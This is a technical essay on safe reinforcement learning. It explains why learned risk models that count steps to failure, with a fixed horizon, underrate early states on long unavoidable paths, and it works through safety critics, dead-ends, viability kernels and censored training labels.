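# Long-horizon causal risk in learned agents: why models that count steps to failure underrate early states

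## Learned risk estimates and the single-track example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained game players, walking robots and simulated drivers this way. Trial and error is a problem when some errors cause serious or irreversible harm, as when a robot breaks in a fall or a car hits a pedestrian. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such errors rare, both during and after training. One standard tool is a second learned model that estimates how dangerous the agent's current situation is. Many of these models can rate a situation as safe because the disaster it leads to is still far off.

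### States, policies and values

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test world called Island Navigation, which illustrates the basic terms well. An agent crosses an island of square cells towards a goal, and some of the cells are water. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the map and the agent's position on it. An *action* is a move left, right, up or down. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance ("go right nine times in ten, otherwise up"). Following a policy from a starting cell produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states the agent passes through and actions it takes. Water cells are *unsafe states*, which the agent must never enter, and entering one is a *failure*. In Island Navigation, a failure brings a negative reward and ends the run. Other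 environments let the run continue and send the agent a separate cost signal.

A policy is good if it collects a lot of reward, but most algorithms count a reward for less the later it arrives. The *discount factor*, for which the usual symbol is γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an event's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to its policy. Computing it does not require following every trajectory to the end, because the values of successive states fit together. One step further along, the same reward of 10 is two steps away and counts for 8.1, and 0.9 × 8.1 is again 7.29. In general

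V(s) = r + γ · V(s′),

where r is the reward for the present step and s′ the state that follows (with an average over the possible next states if chance plays a part). This is the *Bellman recursion*. Learning algorithms rely on it heavily. They move the estimate for one state towards r plus γ times their current estimate for the next state, a practice that goes by the name of *bootstrapping*.

The same recursion works for danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, set c = 1 in an unsafe state and c = 0 in every other, end the run at the first failure, and define the risk of taking an action in a state as

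risk now = c + (1 − c) · γ · (expected risk one step later).

If γ is 1, this number is the probability that the agent ever fails while following its policy. If γ is below 1, it is a discounted version of that probability. A learned function that estimates this number is called a *safety critic*.

An engineer can usually say which states are failures. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, give the examples of a robot that has fallen down and a robot hand that has dropped its object. The states that lead to failure are much harder to list. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, describe a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is already too close and too fast to stop. To label that state as one where failure is unavoidable, an engineer would have to work out the physics of braking in advance. Thomas and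 colleagues therefore ask the engineer to specify only the failures, and the agent has to learn from experience which earlier states lead to them.

### What a risk estimate is for

A *risk estimate* is any learned number or distribution that describes how dangerous a state or action is; a safety critic is one kind. The simplest use of a risk estimate is to filter actions. Srinivasan and colleagues set a policy's probability of choosing an action to zero if the action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues draw an action from the policy and run it only if its estimated failure probability is below the threshold. Otherwise they draw again, and if no action passes after 100 rounds, they run the one with the lowest estimate.

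Thananjeyan and colleagues instead switch between two policies. The first pursues the task and ignores safety. When the estimated risk of its proposed action passes a threshold, a second policy, the *recovery policy*, which has learned only to reduce risk, acts in its place. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, adjust the proposed action rather than replace it. Working with a simulated four-legged robot, they make the smallest change that keeps predicted safety from dropping too far. Predicted safety is the estimated chance that the robot gets through the next H steps without a failure. H is the *horizon*, the number of future steps a risk estimate covers.

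Risk can also enter earlier, as a penalty during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues subtract a multiple of the estimated risk from the training objective and raise the multiple while the risk exceeds its limit. Thomas and colleagues do not use a separate risk estimate. They treat failure as a state that the agent never leaves, with a large negative reward at every step, so the ordinary value function accounts for the danger.

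Mani and colleagues append the estimate to the state, and the policy learns how to use it. They reason that some states, such as being in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, are dangerous largely regardless of who is driving. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) applied the idea to recorded traffic, with mixed results. With one training algorithm, the success rate rose from 0.81 to 0.90 on data from Waymo but fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on a second dataset, NuPlan. Outside driving and robotics, *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard for language-model agents that operate software tools. The guard predicts how a half-finished task will continue and blocks the next action if the predicted continuation ends in harm.

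In nearly all of these designs, a low estimate triggers no precaution. The filter lets the action through, the recovery policy stays idle, the penalty stays small, and a policy that takes the estimate as input gets the same number it would get in a harmless state. An estimate that is too high also causes problems, since an agent that avoids everything gets nothing done, but the designer will soon notice the poor task performance. An estimate that is too low many steps before a failure may go unnoticed until the failure happens. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately bias their critic upwards, but the size of the bias depends on how much more likely an action is under the current policy than in the recorded data. It doesn't depend on the distance to the failure, so it offers no particular protection against distant failures.

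### A limitation and its authors' reply

Counting steps to the nearest failure works as a natural measure of danger in Island Navigation. Before training any risk model, Mani and colleagues gave the agent its Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell, which is the number of horizontal and vertical moves needed to reach it. They drew each run at random from four versions of the map so that the agent could not rely on memorising a route. With the distance as an extra input, the agent learned low values for cells one move from water and high values for cells three moves away, explored the island and settled on an optimal policy. Without it, an agent trained with the same algorithm came to rate every cell as bad and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the run timed out at 100 steps.

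On the island, distance from the water is a good proxy for risk because the agent can turn round. An agent three moves from the water has to make at least three wrong moves to reach it, and has a chance to walk back after each one. If the agent could not turn round, distance would no longer be a reliable guide to danger.

The full version of Mani and colleagues' method replaces the given distance with a steps-to-cost model, a neural network that predicts how many actions remain before an unsafe state. In discussing the method's limitations, they give the example of the start of a long single-way track that leads to an unsafe state. They write that this starting state is "actually very risky for the agent", but that the model would represent it as "low risk or safe" because so many actions remain before the failure. They say the method has difficulty with long-horizon causal mechanisms more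 generally.

They reply that such examples, while challenging, "are not typical for most embodied or otherwise high-risk agents". They offer no survey or count in support, so the claim still needs testing. It does have some merit. Thomas and colleagues start from much the same premise, and their car example supports it, since a driver who looks ahead as far as the stopping distance will see every collision in time to brake. Ju and colleagues do write that many failures of walking robots are delayed, and that a slight scuff of the foot can put the robot in an unrecoverable state several steps later, but several steps is far fewer than a hundred. The claim looks harder to defend for agents without a body. Xiong and colleagues illustrate delayed harm with an agent that plans a driver update for one job that would break a graphics workflow it had set up for another, and *Locating Hidden Failures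 Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to a single early mistake that the agent rarely catches or reverses.

### The junction, the track and the ledge

In a small example of the problem, an agent stands at a junction. It can stay on the main road, which is always safe, or enter a track of 100 cells. On the track, it moves forward one cell per step whatever it does, and the step out of the last cell is a failure. The first cell is 100 steps from certain failure, the second is 99, and the last is one.

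There is a ledge beside the track, which the agent reaches by another route. On the ledge, the agent is one step from failure. The policy picks the wrong move there with probability 0.01, and the agent fails. Otherwise it picks the right move, and the agent is permanently safe.

| State | Fewest steps to failure | Chance of ever failing under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, past the junction | no failure possible | 0 |
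| Junction | 101 | the policy's chance of entering the track |
| First track cell | 100 | 1 |
| Last track cell | 1 | 1 |
| Ledge | 1 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column follows from the recursion for risk with γ = 1. The last track cell always leads to failure, so its risk is 1. Each earlier track cell always leads to the next, so its risk is also 1, all the way back to the first cell. The risk on the ledge is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. If 1,000 agents started in each place, all 1,000 would fail from the first track cell and about 10 would fail from the ledge.

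A plain step count ranks the two states the other way round because the ledge is 100 times nearer to failure, even though it is 100 times less likely to lead to it. A filter that rejects any move into a state with fewer than 20 steps to failure would keep the agent off the ledge, where it would almost certainly have been fine, and allow the turn into the track. A recovery policy that takes over at 20 steps does no better, because it gets control in cell 81, 80 steps after failure became unavoidable. A warning could change the outcome only at the junction, where the step count is largest.

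The steps-to-cost model produces a distribution over step counts, which can describe the ledge more accurately because 99 in 100 trajectories from it contain no failure. Outcomes don't vary this way on the track, where every trajectory from the first cell fails after exactly 100 steps. A model that infers danger from the delay will still misjudge the risk there.

None of this is hard for someone who has a map of the track. Thomas and colleagues remark in a footnote that safety is essentially trivial when the states fit in a table and each action has one certain result, and the track meets both conditions. Risk is harder to estimate when a model has to learn it from a limited number of trajectories, usually over far more states than anyone could list. For the first track cell, at least, we know the correct estimate is 1.

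## How far, how likely, and whether it can still be avoided

In the first track cell, the agent is 100 steps from failure, and its probability of failing is 1. The first number measures how far away failure is, and the second how likely it is. People use the word "risk" for both, and also for whether the agent could still escape if it did everything right from then on. The same state can look very risky by one of these measures and much less so by another.

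### Three quantities

Suppose an agent starts in state s and follows its policy. Let T be the number of actions it takes until it first enters an unsafe state, with T infinite if it never does. Chance may make T vary from run to run, so a full answer to "how far?" is a list of probabilities, the *distribution of steps to failure*:

p(t | s) = the probability that T = t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

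The list can add up to less than 1, because some runs never fail. Its sum is the *eventual failure probability*:

F(s) = p(1 | s) + p(2 | s) + p(3 | s) + …

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines the chance of reaching a goal in the same way. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and chance outcomes.) Each term covers the runs that first arrive at step t, so no run counts twice. The sum discards the timing, so a failure at step 1,000 adds as much to F as one at step 1.

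F describes a state and a policy together, and a better policy may have a lower F in the same state. The *lowest achievable failure probability*, L(s), is the smallest eventual failure probability that any policy can reach from s. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and everywhere else

L(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of the expected L(s′) after a.

This is the safety critic's recursion with γ = 1, except that it uses the best action for avoiding failure instead of the action the policy would choose. A state with L(s) = 1 is a *dead-end*, where failure is certain whatever the agent does.

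With γ = 1, the recursion can have more than one solution. The main road leads only to more main road, so there the equation reduces to L = L, and 0.7 satisfies it as well as 0 does. The correct solution is the smallest one that is not negative. A program can find it by setting L to 0 in every state that is not itself unsafe and then applying the recursion repeatedly. Kolobov and colleagues let their planner start from arbitrary guesses instead, so whenever its values settle, it has to check for such loops and break them.

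### Four states compared

Another state, for comparison, is an open road with an obstacle visible 100 steps ahead. The agent can change lane at any step, after which it is permanently safe. Its policy changes lane with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise drives straight on. The agent hits the obstacle only if it drives straight on at all 100 steps, which has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. At the junction, we assume the policy enters the track 2% of the time.

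| State | Steps to failure | F, eventual failure probability | L, lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 101 with probability 0.02, otherwise never | 0.02 | 0 |
| First track cell | always 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Ledge | 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise never | 0.01 | 0 |
| Start of the open road | 100 with probability 0.00003, otherwise never | 0.00003 | 0 |

The first track cell and the start of the open road are equally far from the nearest failure, but every run from the track cell fails, compared with about one in 38,000 from the start of the road. The junction looks safest of the four by distance, yet it has the second-highest F, after the track.

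L separates the track from the other three but does not distinguish among them. That is right if the question is whether a warning could still help, since a perfectly careful agent would be safe in all three. L is less useful to an engineer deciding whether to let this particular agent, with its present habits, onto the ledge, because F is the relevant number for that decision.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, draws the same distinction between a dead end for one policy and a dead end for every policy. If the policy always turned into the track, the junction would have F = 1 and L = 0. Replacing the policy would save an agent at the junction but not one already on the track.

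Since F depends on the policy, a model's estimates also depend on which policies produced the trajectories it learns from. Mani and colleagues train their steps-to-cost model on runs from many policies the agent followed during training, because they want an estimate tied to the state rather than to the current policy. Suppose half the recorded visits to the junction come from an early policy that entered the track half the time, and the other half from the present policy. Then 26% of the visits end in failure, whereas F for the present policy is 0.02 and L is 0.

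### The case for distance

Mani and colleagues call distance from the water "a reasonable proxy" for safety on their island. Their full method looks only a limited number of steps ahead because they assume that near-term safety matters more and that knowing about it is enough to navigate safely. They don't argue for this at length, but a fair argument would be that nearer failures are more likely, distant failures leave time to react, and estimates of the near future are more accurate.

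A small calculation shows when the premise about likelihood holds. Take an endless strip of land with water at one end. At each step the agent moves one cell towards the water with probability q and one cell away from it otherwise. Let x be the chance that it ever gets one cell closer than it is now. Either it moves closer at once, or it moves away and then has two cells to make up, so

x = q + (1 − q) · x².

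The smaller solution is x = q/(1 − q) if q is below one half, and x = 1 otherwise. An agent d cells from the water has to get one cell closer d times, so its eventual failure probability F is x^d. With q = 0.1, this is 0.11 from one cell away and 0.0014 from three. Distance predicts failure well in this case, and the island is presumably like this for any agent that has learned to avoid water. With q = 0.5, however, F is 1 at every distance. Distance is therefore uninformative about eventual failure, even without a track, if the agent wanders towards the water as often as away from it and has no safe place to settle.

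The premise can also be misleading even when it is true. Suppose a machine has a 0.001 probability of breaking down at each step, whatever it does. It is more likely to break down at step 1 than at step 500, which fits the premise. It is certain to break down eventually, but the probability that it does so in the first 100 steps is less than 10%. A model that looks only 100 steps ahead therefore covers less than a tenth of the risk.

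When the concern is time to react, the premise fits a braking car well. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) considers a robot moving in a straight line. At speed v and with maximum deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20. If a fixed obstacle ahead is closer than this, the robot has not yet collided but will, whatever it does. If the robot is travelling at 20 metres per second and the obstacle is approaching at the same speed, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it retreats as fast as the obstacle advances, so it needs a gap of 160 metres instead of 40. Fraichard grants that in a static environment a robot is safe if it looks as far ahead as its stopping time.

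The car has time to react because it can stop, and a stopped car in a static environment is safe, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, imagines a small plane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once it is inside, there may be no series of actions that avoids a crash, although the crash may come much later. Like the agent on the track, the pilot has time left but cannot use it to prevent the failure. This invented example shows that embodied agents can also end up in such situations, but not how common they are.

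Time to react depends on how many steps remain before the point of no return, and the number of steps to failure is a poor substitute for that count. The agent has 100 chances to change lane at the start of the open road but none in the first track cell.

The remaining premise, that near estimates are more accurate, is usually true, because errors accumulate as a model predicts further ahead. But an estimate's accuracy doesn't determine the size of the danger. If a model can't predict what happens after step 20, the danger after that step is unknown, and a designer who sets it to zero is making an unsupported assumption. The far future also isn't always harder to predict. On the track nothing branches, so anyone who knows the rules can predict step 100 as easily as step 1.

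A rough estimate may also be enough to make the decision. Suppose a model at the junction can only narrow the probability of failure from entering the track to between 0.3 and 1. If the main road is known to be safe, that is ample reason to stay on it.

### Low estimates that are right

Some early states on the way to a failure are safe, and a model should rate them that way. The start of the open road is one example. The hazard is visible, the agent has 100 opportunities to avoid it, and even a policy that is slow to react almost always does. A model that rated this state at 0.00003 would be correct, while a rating of 0.5 would produce an agent that avoids roads altogether.

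The mistake is easy to make when working backwards from failures. In the one road run in 38,000 that ends in a collision, every one of the 100 cells led to it. The record of that run looks the same as the record of a run down the track, with 100 states followed by a failure. Only the other runs from the same starting state reveal the difference, because nearly all of them end safely on the road, while all of them end in failure on the track. Checking an estimate therefore requires collecting every visit to a state, including those that were not followed by a failure.

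A risk estimate is too low if it is below the true probability it is meant to measure. An estimate of 0.1 for F would be far too low in the first track cell and far too high at the start of the open road. The complaint against Mani and colleagues' model concerns states like the first track cell. They reply that such states are unusual for agents with bodies, but this does not correct the model's estimate for those states.

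### The danger an action adds

At the junction F is only 0.02, which may look too low for the place where all the trouble begins. It isn't, because it averages over what the policy might do there, and 98% of the time the policy does the right thing. To describe the wrong turn itself, one has to compare actions. Write L(s, a) for the expected value of L one step after the agent takes action a in state s. The danger that the action adds is

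added danger(s, a) = L(s, a) − the smallest L(s, a′) among all available actions a′.

Entering the track leads to a state with L = 1, and staying on the main road leads to one with L = 0. Entering therefore adds 1 − 0 = 1, the largest amount possible, while staying adds 0. The policy enters the track 2% of the time, so the state's risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.

On the track, each step adds nothing, because the agent has no other move and L was already 1. On the open road, driving straight on adds nothing for the first 99 steps, because the agent can still change lane later, but the hundredth step adds 1. The two trajectories are the same length and both end in failure, but their decisive actions are at opposite ends.

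There is an exact relation between these quantities:

F(s) = L(s) + the expected total of the danger added by all the agent's actions from s onwards.

L can rise on average only when the agent takes an action that is worse than the best one, and the average rise is the danger that action adds. L ends at 1 in a run that fails and approaches 0 in a run that never fails, so its average final value is F, the probability of eventual failure. The formula splits F into a part that no policy could avoid and a part due to the agent's choices. In a learned system, L is only an estimate, which makes it harder to work out which decision mattered.

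The definition assumes that the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. Someone who distrusts its later behaviour can replace L with F. The two versions give the same result at the junction but different results for stepping onto the ledge from safe ground. With L, that step adds nothing, because a careful agent would leave the ledge unharmed. With F, it adds 0.01, the chance that this agent will slip. A filter that has to protect a clumsy agent should probably use F.

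*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses much the same comparison to define blame. It starts from how much more likely a bad outcome is after action a than after an alternative a′. If a′ would have cost more, it multiplies that difference by (N − extra cost)/N, where N sets how much costs count. The blame for a is the largest result across the alternatives. If the main road costs 4 units more than the track and N is 10, the blame for entering the track falls from 1 to 0.6. The added danger is still 1, because the cost of the main road doesn't affect how dangerous the track is.

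Blame also differs from danger because it depends on what the agent believes. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the probabilities that the agent itself assigns, so an agent that has no idea where the track leads may deserve no blame for entering it. The danger it adds depends on where the track really leads, and a model trained to estimate that danger has to predict this correctly whether or not the agent does.

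### Dead-ends, inevitable collisions and viability

Researchers in planning, robotics and control theory developed concepts closely related to L while working on different problems. In goal-oriented planning, a program searches for the most efficient way to a goal when actions have uncertain outcomes. The standard model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, which rules out dead-ends. Kolobov and colleagues drop that assumption and define a dead-end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. This definition is broader than the one used in safety. LaValle describes a car that has entered a blind alley and cannot reverse. It will never reach a destination outside the alley, but it can stop and stay unharmed.

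Kolobov and colleagues also examine the common practice of giving dead-ends a finite penalty and minimising the expected cost. In one of their examples, an agent can reach the goal for certain at a cost of 3, or take an action that costs 1 and leads to a dead-end half the time. With a penalty of 4, the second option also has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two options rank equally even though their failure probabilities are 0 and 0.5. They prove that with a large enough penalty, the planner first minimises the chance of failure and uses cost only to break ties. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, although a value of 500, picked by inspection, worked on all their test problems. Otsubo objects that always minimising the failure probability can make a policy too cautious, and instead looks for the lowest-cost policy whose failure probability stays below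 a chosen limit.

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines a robot's state as an inevitable collision state if a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows from there. LaValle writes the same idea as a set, which contains a state if, for every possible sequence of controls, the robot is in an obstacle at some time t > 0. The definition puts no upper limit on t, so the set includes states where an unavoidable crash is an hour away as well as states where it is a second away. In a world without chance, these are the states with L = 1.

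The definition is hard to apply because checking a state exactly would mean checking every possible future of unlimited length. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state belongs to the set. Working robots therefore use simpler checks. Fraichard describes MAid, an automated wheelchair that its developers tested in the main railway station in Ulm. Its navigation system accounted for other people's motion but accepted a velocity that would lead to a collision, as long as the collision was beyond a fixed time horizon.

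Fraichard found that this wheelchair and several museum guide robots each broke at least one of his three safety conditions, which require a robot to consider its own dynamics, consider the future motion of other objects, and look ahead without a time limit. Yet they had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. He suggests that people got out of the way, though he admits this is a provocative conjecture. If he is right, a good record among people who move aside is weak evidence that a short look-ahead is enough.

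Control theorists start from the states that are still safe. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999), lecture notes that followed his 1991 book *Viability Theory*, defines the *viability kernel* of a set K as the states from which at least one possible course of events stays in K. A stricter property, *invariance*, requires every possible course of events to stay in K. If K is the set of all states that are not failures, the junction is in the viability kernel, because the agent can stay on the main road. It does not have the invariance property, because the agent can also turn onto the track. The main road past the junction has both properties. The track has neither, because no course of events from there stays in K.

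The idea applies beyond vehicles. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) computes a viability kernel for a lake and the farms around it. From some states that still satisfy every constraint, the lake will become eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients) or farming will become unsustainable within a finite time, even under the most severe controls.

Aubin's kernel sorts states into two classes, which is too coarse where chance plays a part. Suppose the agent has to cross a patch of ice on which it slips and fails 5% of the time however carefully it walks. On the near side, L is 0.05, so the state is neither safe nor doomed. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define a kernel for each confidence level β as the set of states from which some policy satisfies the constraints up to a final time with probability at least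 β. The near side is in the kernel for β = 0.9 but not for β = 0.99. They compute the highest achievable probability of staying safe by working backwards from the final time, choosing the best action at each step. One minus that probability is L, restricted to failures before the final time.

That restriction can matter a great deal. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) approximates the full kernel by the states that can stay acceptable up to time k. It describes this as an approximation from above, since the set contains every state that is viable forever and possibly others that are not. With k = 50, the first 50 cells of the track still count as viable, and they are not all excluded until k = 100. If the track were 1,000 cells long, k = 100 would leave 900 doomed cells in the set treated as safe.

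## Models that count steps to failure, and what lies beyond their horizon

The steps-to-cost model covers a fixed number of future steps, like a viability kernel computed only up to time k. Mani and colleagues set that number to 40 or 80, depending on the task. The first cell of the example track is 100 steps from failure, beyond either limit, so the model's rating of that cell depends on how the researchers turn recorded runs into training examples.

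### From recorded runs to a distribution

The model is a neural network, usually a small one with two hidden layers of 64 units. It takes a state and outputs a list of probabilities, where entry t is the estimated probability that the agent enters an unsafe state in exactly t steps. The list ends at the *safety horizon*, H_s, which is much shorter than a full run. Mani and colleagues instead use the last entry for the probability that the agent stays safe throughout the horizon.

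When a run ends, the training program labels each state in it with the number of actions the agent took from there until the failure. If the agent failed at step 30, its state at step 10 gets the label 20. If the run contained no failure, every state in it gets the label H_s.

For a visit with label δ, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log p(δ),

where p(δ) is the probability that the model currently gives to that label. The loss is 0 if this probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Over many visits to the same state, the average loss is smallest when the list matches the frequencies of the labels. If 3 visits in 100 led to a failure 12 steps later and the other 97 led to none, the ideal output has 0.03 in entry 12 and 0.97 in the last entry.

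Mani and colleagues shorten the list by grouping consecutive step counts into bins. With four steps to a bin, a horizon of 80 steps needs 20 numbers and a horizon of 40 needs 10. They used a horizon of 80 for two navigation tasks and 40 for all the others.

Training the model only on runs from the current policy would describe that policy best, but covering enough of the state space would take many new runs, some of them dangerous. Runs from the whole of training cover more states, but many come from policies that no longer resemble the current one. Mani and colleagues compromise by keeping a store of fixed size and discarding the oldest runs when it is full, so the model learns from a mixture of recent policies.

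Finally, the policy receives the list along with the state. When the state is a camera image, the policy receives the list along with features that another network has extracted from the image. Training is delicate because every update to the steps-to-cost model changes the policy's input. With algorithms that update the policy at every step, the method therefore updates the steps-to-cost model much less often.

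### Gains on four tasks

Mani and colleagues added the model to several existing algorithms and compared each with its original version. These included Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which raises the reward while trying to keep expected cost under a limit, and CRPO, which alternates between raising the reward and reducing the cost. In AdroitHandPen, a simulated hand turns a pen and fails if the pen drops. In SafeMetaDrive, a car drives through traffic and incurs a cost for each collision. PointGoal1 is a navigation task with hazardous regions, and PointButton1 adds moving obstacles and buttons the agent must not press.

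| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with the model | CRPO | CRPO with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdroitHandPen, failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| SafeMetaDrive, success rate | 0.088 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| SafeMetaDrive, total cost | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,966 | 2,889 |
| PointGoal1, reward per run | 6.25 | 11.63 | 7.49 | 10.49 |
| PointGoal1, cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.51 |

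With CPO, the hand drops the pen 28% less often during training, and the car succeeds about five times as often. These are averages over five training runs, and the car's success rate of 0.47 varies a lot, with a spread of 0.34. The benefit is often larger for the task than for safety. On PointGoal1, CPO's reward rises by 86% while its cost falls by about 7%, and CRPO's driving cost hardly changes.

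On these tasks, the policy seems to benefit from information about how far away failure is, not only how likely it is. When Mani and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single estimate of the current policy's failure probability, CPO did not improve, which they think is because CPO already estimates future cost. A distribution trained only on the current policy's runs did help, though less than one trained on the pooled runs.

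### The track at horizons of 80 and 40

Cell n of the track is 101 − n steps from failure, so a horizon of 80 excludes the first 20 cells and a horizon of 40 excludes the first 60. In each case, binning also makes the next four cells indistinguishable from runs without a failure. With a horizon of 80, for example, the last bin covers steps 77 to 80 and also holds all of these runs, because they are labeled 80.

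The *failure mass* is the sum of the probabilities in all the bins before the last one. If training is perfect and the program labels any failure beyond the horizon as H_s, this sum is the model's estimate of the probability that the agent will fail before the last bin.

| State | Steps to failure | Failure mass, horizon 80 | Failure mass, horizon 40 | F, eventual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
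| Track cell 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Track cell 24 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Track cell 25 | 76 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Track cell 65 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ledge | 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise never | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the longer horizon, the estimate jumps from 0 to 1 between cells 24 and 25, although the agent's prospects are the same in both cells. With the shorter horizon, the jump comes 40 cells later.

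The model gives no warning at the junction, the only place where one could help. Of the visits to the junction, 98% lead to no failure and 2% lead to a failure 101 steps later. Both groups fall in the last bin, so the output is the same as on the main road. With four steps to a bin, the horizon would have to be at least 108 steps to separate the two groups. Even then, the model would assign a probability of 0.02 to a late bin without showing which turn is dangerous, because its input is the state and not the action.

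The policy can still learn from the costs themselves to avoid the track. CPO's estimate of future cost does not stop after 80 steps, although discounting gives less weight to costs that far away. The flaw in the steps-to-cost model means only that the agent gets no extra help with this decision.

### When the record ends before the failure

The table above assumes that the program gives late failures the label H_s, but Mani and colleagues don't specify this. Their labelling rule gives the first track cell the label 100, while their printed loss only has terms for labels from 1 to H_s. If the program follows the formula literally, the loss for that visit is 0 whatever the model predicts, which effectively drops the visit from training. If the program first caps the label at 80, it treats the visit like one from a run without failure.

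Capping fits their description better because the last entry is supposed to be the probability of staying safe throughout the horizon, and a run that fails at step 100 stays safe for the first 80 steps. Capping would also produce the low rating they describe for the start of a long track.

The choice changes the estimate in states with mixed outcomes. Suppose that 10% of the runs from a state fail within the horizon, 50% fail later and 40% never fail, so F is 0.6. Capping gives a failure mass of 0.1, which is correct for the next 80 steps. Dropping removes the late failures, which leaves half the runs, and a fifth of those fail, so the failure mass is 0.2. In general, if a share a of runs fails within the horizon and a share b fails later, dropping gives a/(1 − b), which is at least a and at most a + b, which is F. Dropping therefore brings the estimate closer to F, but only by accident,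 and the estimate is still too low whenever some runs fail late and some never fail. In the first track cell, dropping removes every example, so the output there depends on what the network has learned from similar-looking states.

The underlying problem is that a failure can still come after the observation ends. Statisticians call an observation *censored* if it ends before the event they are waiting for. When a five-year medical trial ends, the doctors know only that the surviving patients lived for at least five years. It would be wrong to record that these patients will live forever, or that they died on the last day. Likewise, after 80 steps on the track without a failure, the correct label for the first cell is "more than 80".

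Censoring can also make labels within the horizon wrong. Suppose runs stop after 100 steps, and the agent reaches the first track cell at step 30. When the run stops, the agent is in cell 71, 30 steps from failure. The run contains no failure, so Mani and colleagues' rule labels every state in it 80, including cell 71. That label would be right if the run had ended because the agent reached its goal, after which it could no longer fail. The rule as they describe it treats both endings the same.

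There is a standard correction. If the program followed a run for c steps without seeing a failure, the loss should use the total probability that the model gives to every outcome later than c, including no failure at all:

loss = −log P(T > c).

Suppose there are 100 recorded visits to a state. For reasons unrelated to danger, 60 of the runs stop after 10 steps. The other 40 continue for up to 80 steps, and 20 of them fail at step 50. The original labels give a failure mass of 20/100 = 0.2, but the 60 short runs contain no information about step 50. Half of the runs that reached it failed there, so with the corrected loss the model learns 0.5.

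The correction cannot recover information that was never recorded. If no run lasts longer than 80 steps, "more than 80" is the correct label for both the first track cell and the main road, so the data do not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires longer runs, or a method that uses the agent's estimates for later cells to update its estimates for earlier ones.

### Late failures and unlikely failures

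Mani and colleagues attribute the low rating to the large number of actions remaining before the failure. This explanation covers two separate faults. The model leaves out failures beyond its horizon, and it can also treat a late failure as unlikely even when that failure falls within the horizon.

Cell 41 is 60 steps from failure. With a horizon of 80, a well-trained model correctly puts all the probability in the bin for steps 57 to 60, so the failure mass is 1. Adding up the bins before the last gives the probability of failure within the horizon.

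Reducing the list to an average step count hides how likely failure is. Suppose half the runs from a state fail at the next step and the other half never fail. Runs without failure have the label 80, so the average label is (1 + 80)/2 = 40.5. In cell 41 every run fails, but the average label is 60. The average therefore makes cell 41 look safer than the other state, although its failure mass is twice as large (1 against 0.5).

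A policy that receives the whole list may make a similar mistake. If most failures in training are easy to avoid from 60 steps away, the policy may learn to ignore a high probability in a far bin. Ignoring it would be harmless on an open road but disastrous somewhere like the track. Giving the policy the failure mass as an extra input would make this distinction easier to learn, with almost no added computation. It wouldn't help in the first 24 cells, where the failure mass is 0.

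### What the horizon test can show

Mani and colleagues varied the horizon on one task, SafeMetaDrive, with two steps per bin. Results improved as the horizon grew to about 50 steps, then levelled off and declined slightly. They suggest that the decline may come from the longer list. In a separate test with the horizon fixed at 40, smaller bins gave better results.

This is good evidence that about 50 steps is enough for that driving task. The car often has to brake or change lanes to avoid traffic, so most collisions probably have recent causes. But a longer horizon can help only if there are more distant failures to reveal. On a task without long tracks, performance would level off in the same way whether or not the model could handle them.

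A more informative test would include delays of known length, for example by training the model on tracks of 25, 50, 100 and 200 cells and varying the horizon for each. If the cut-off causes the low ratings, the estimate for each track's first cell should jump once the horizon exceeds that track's length.

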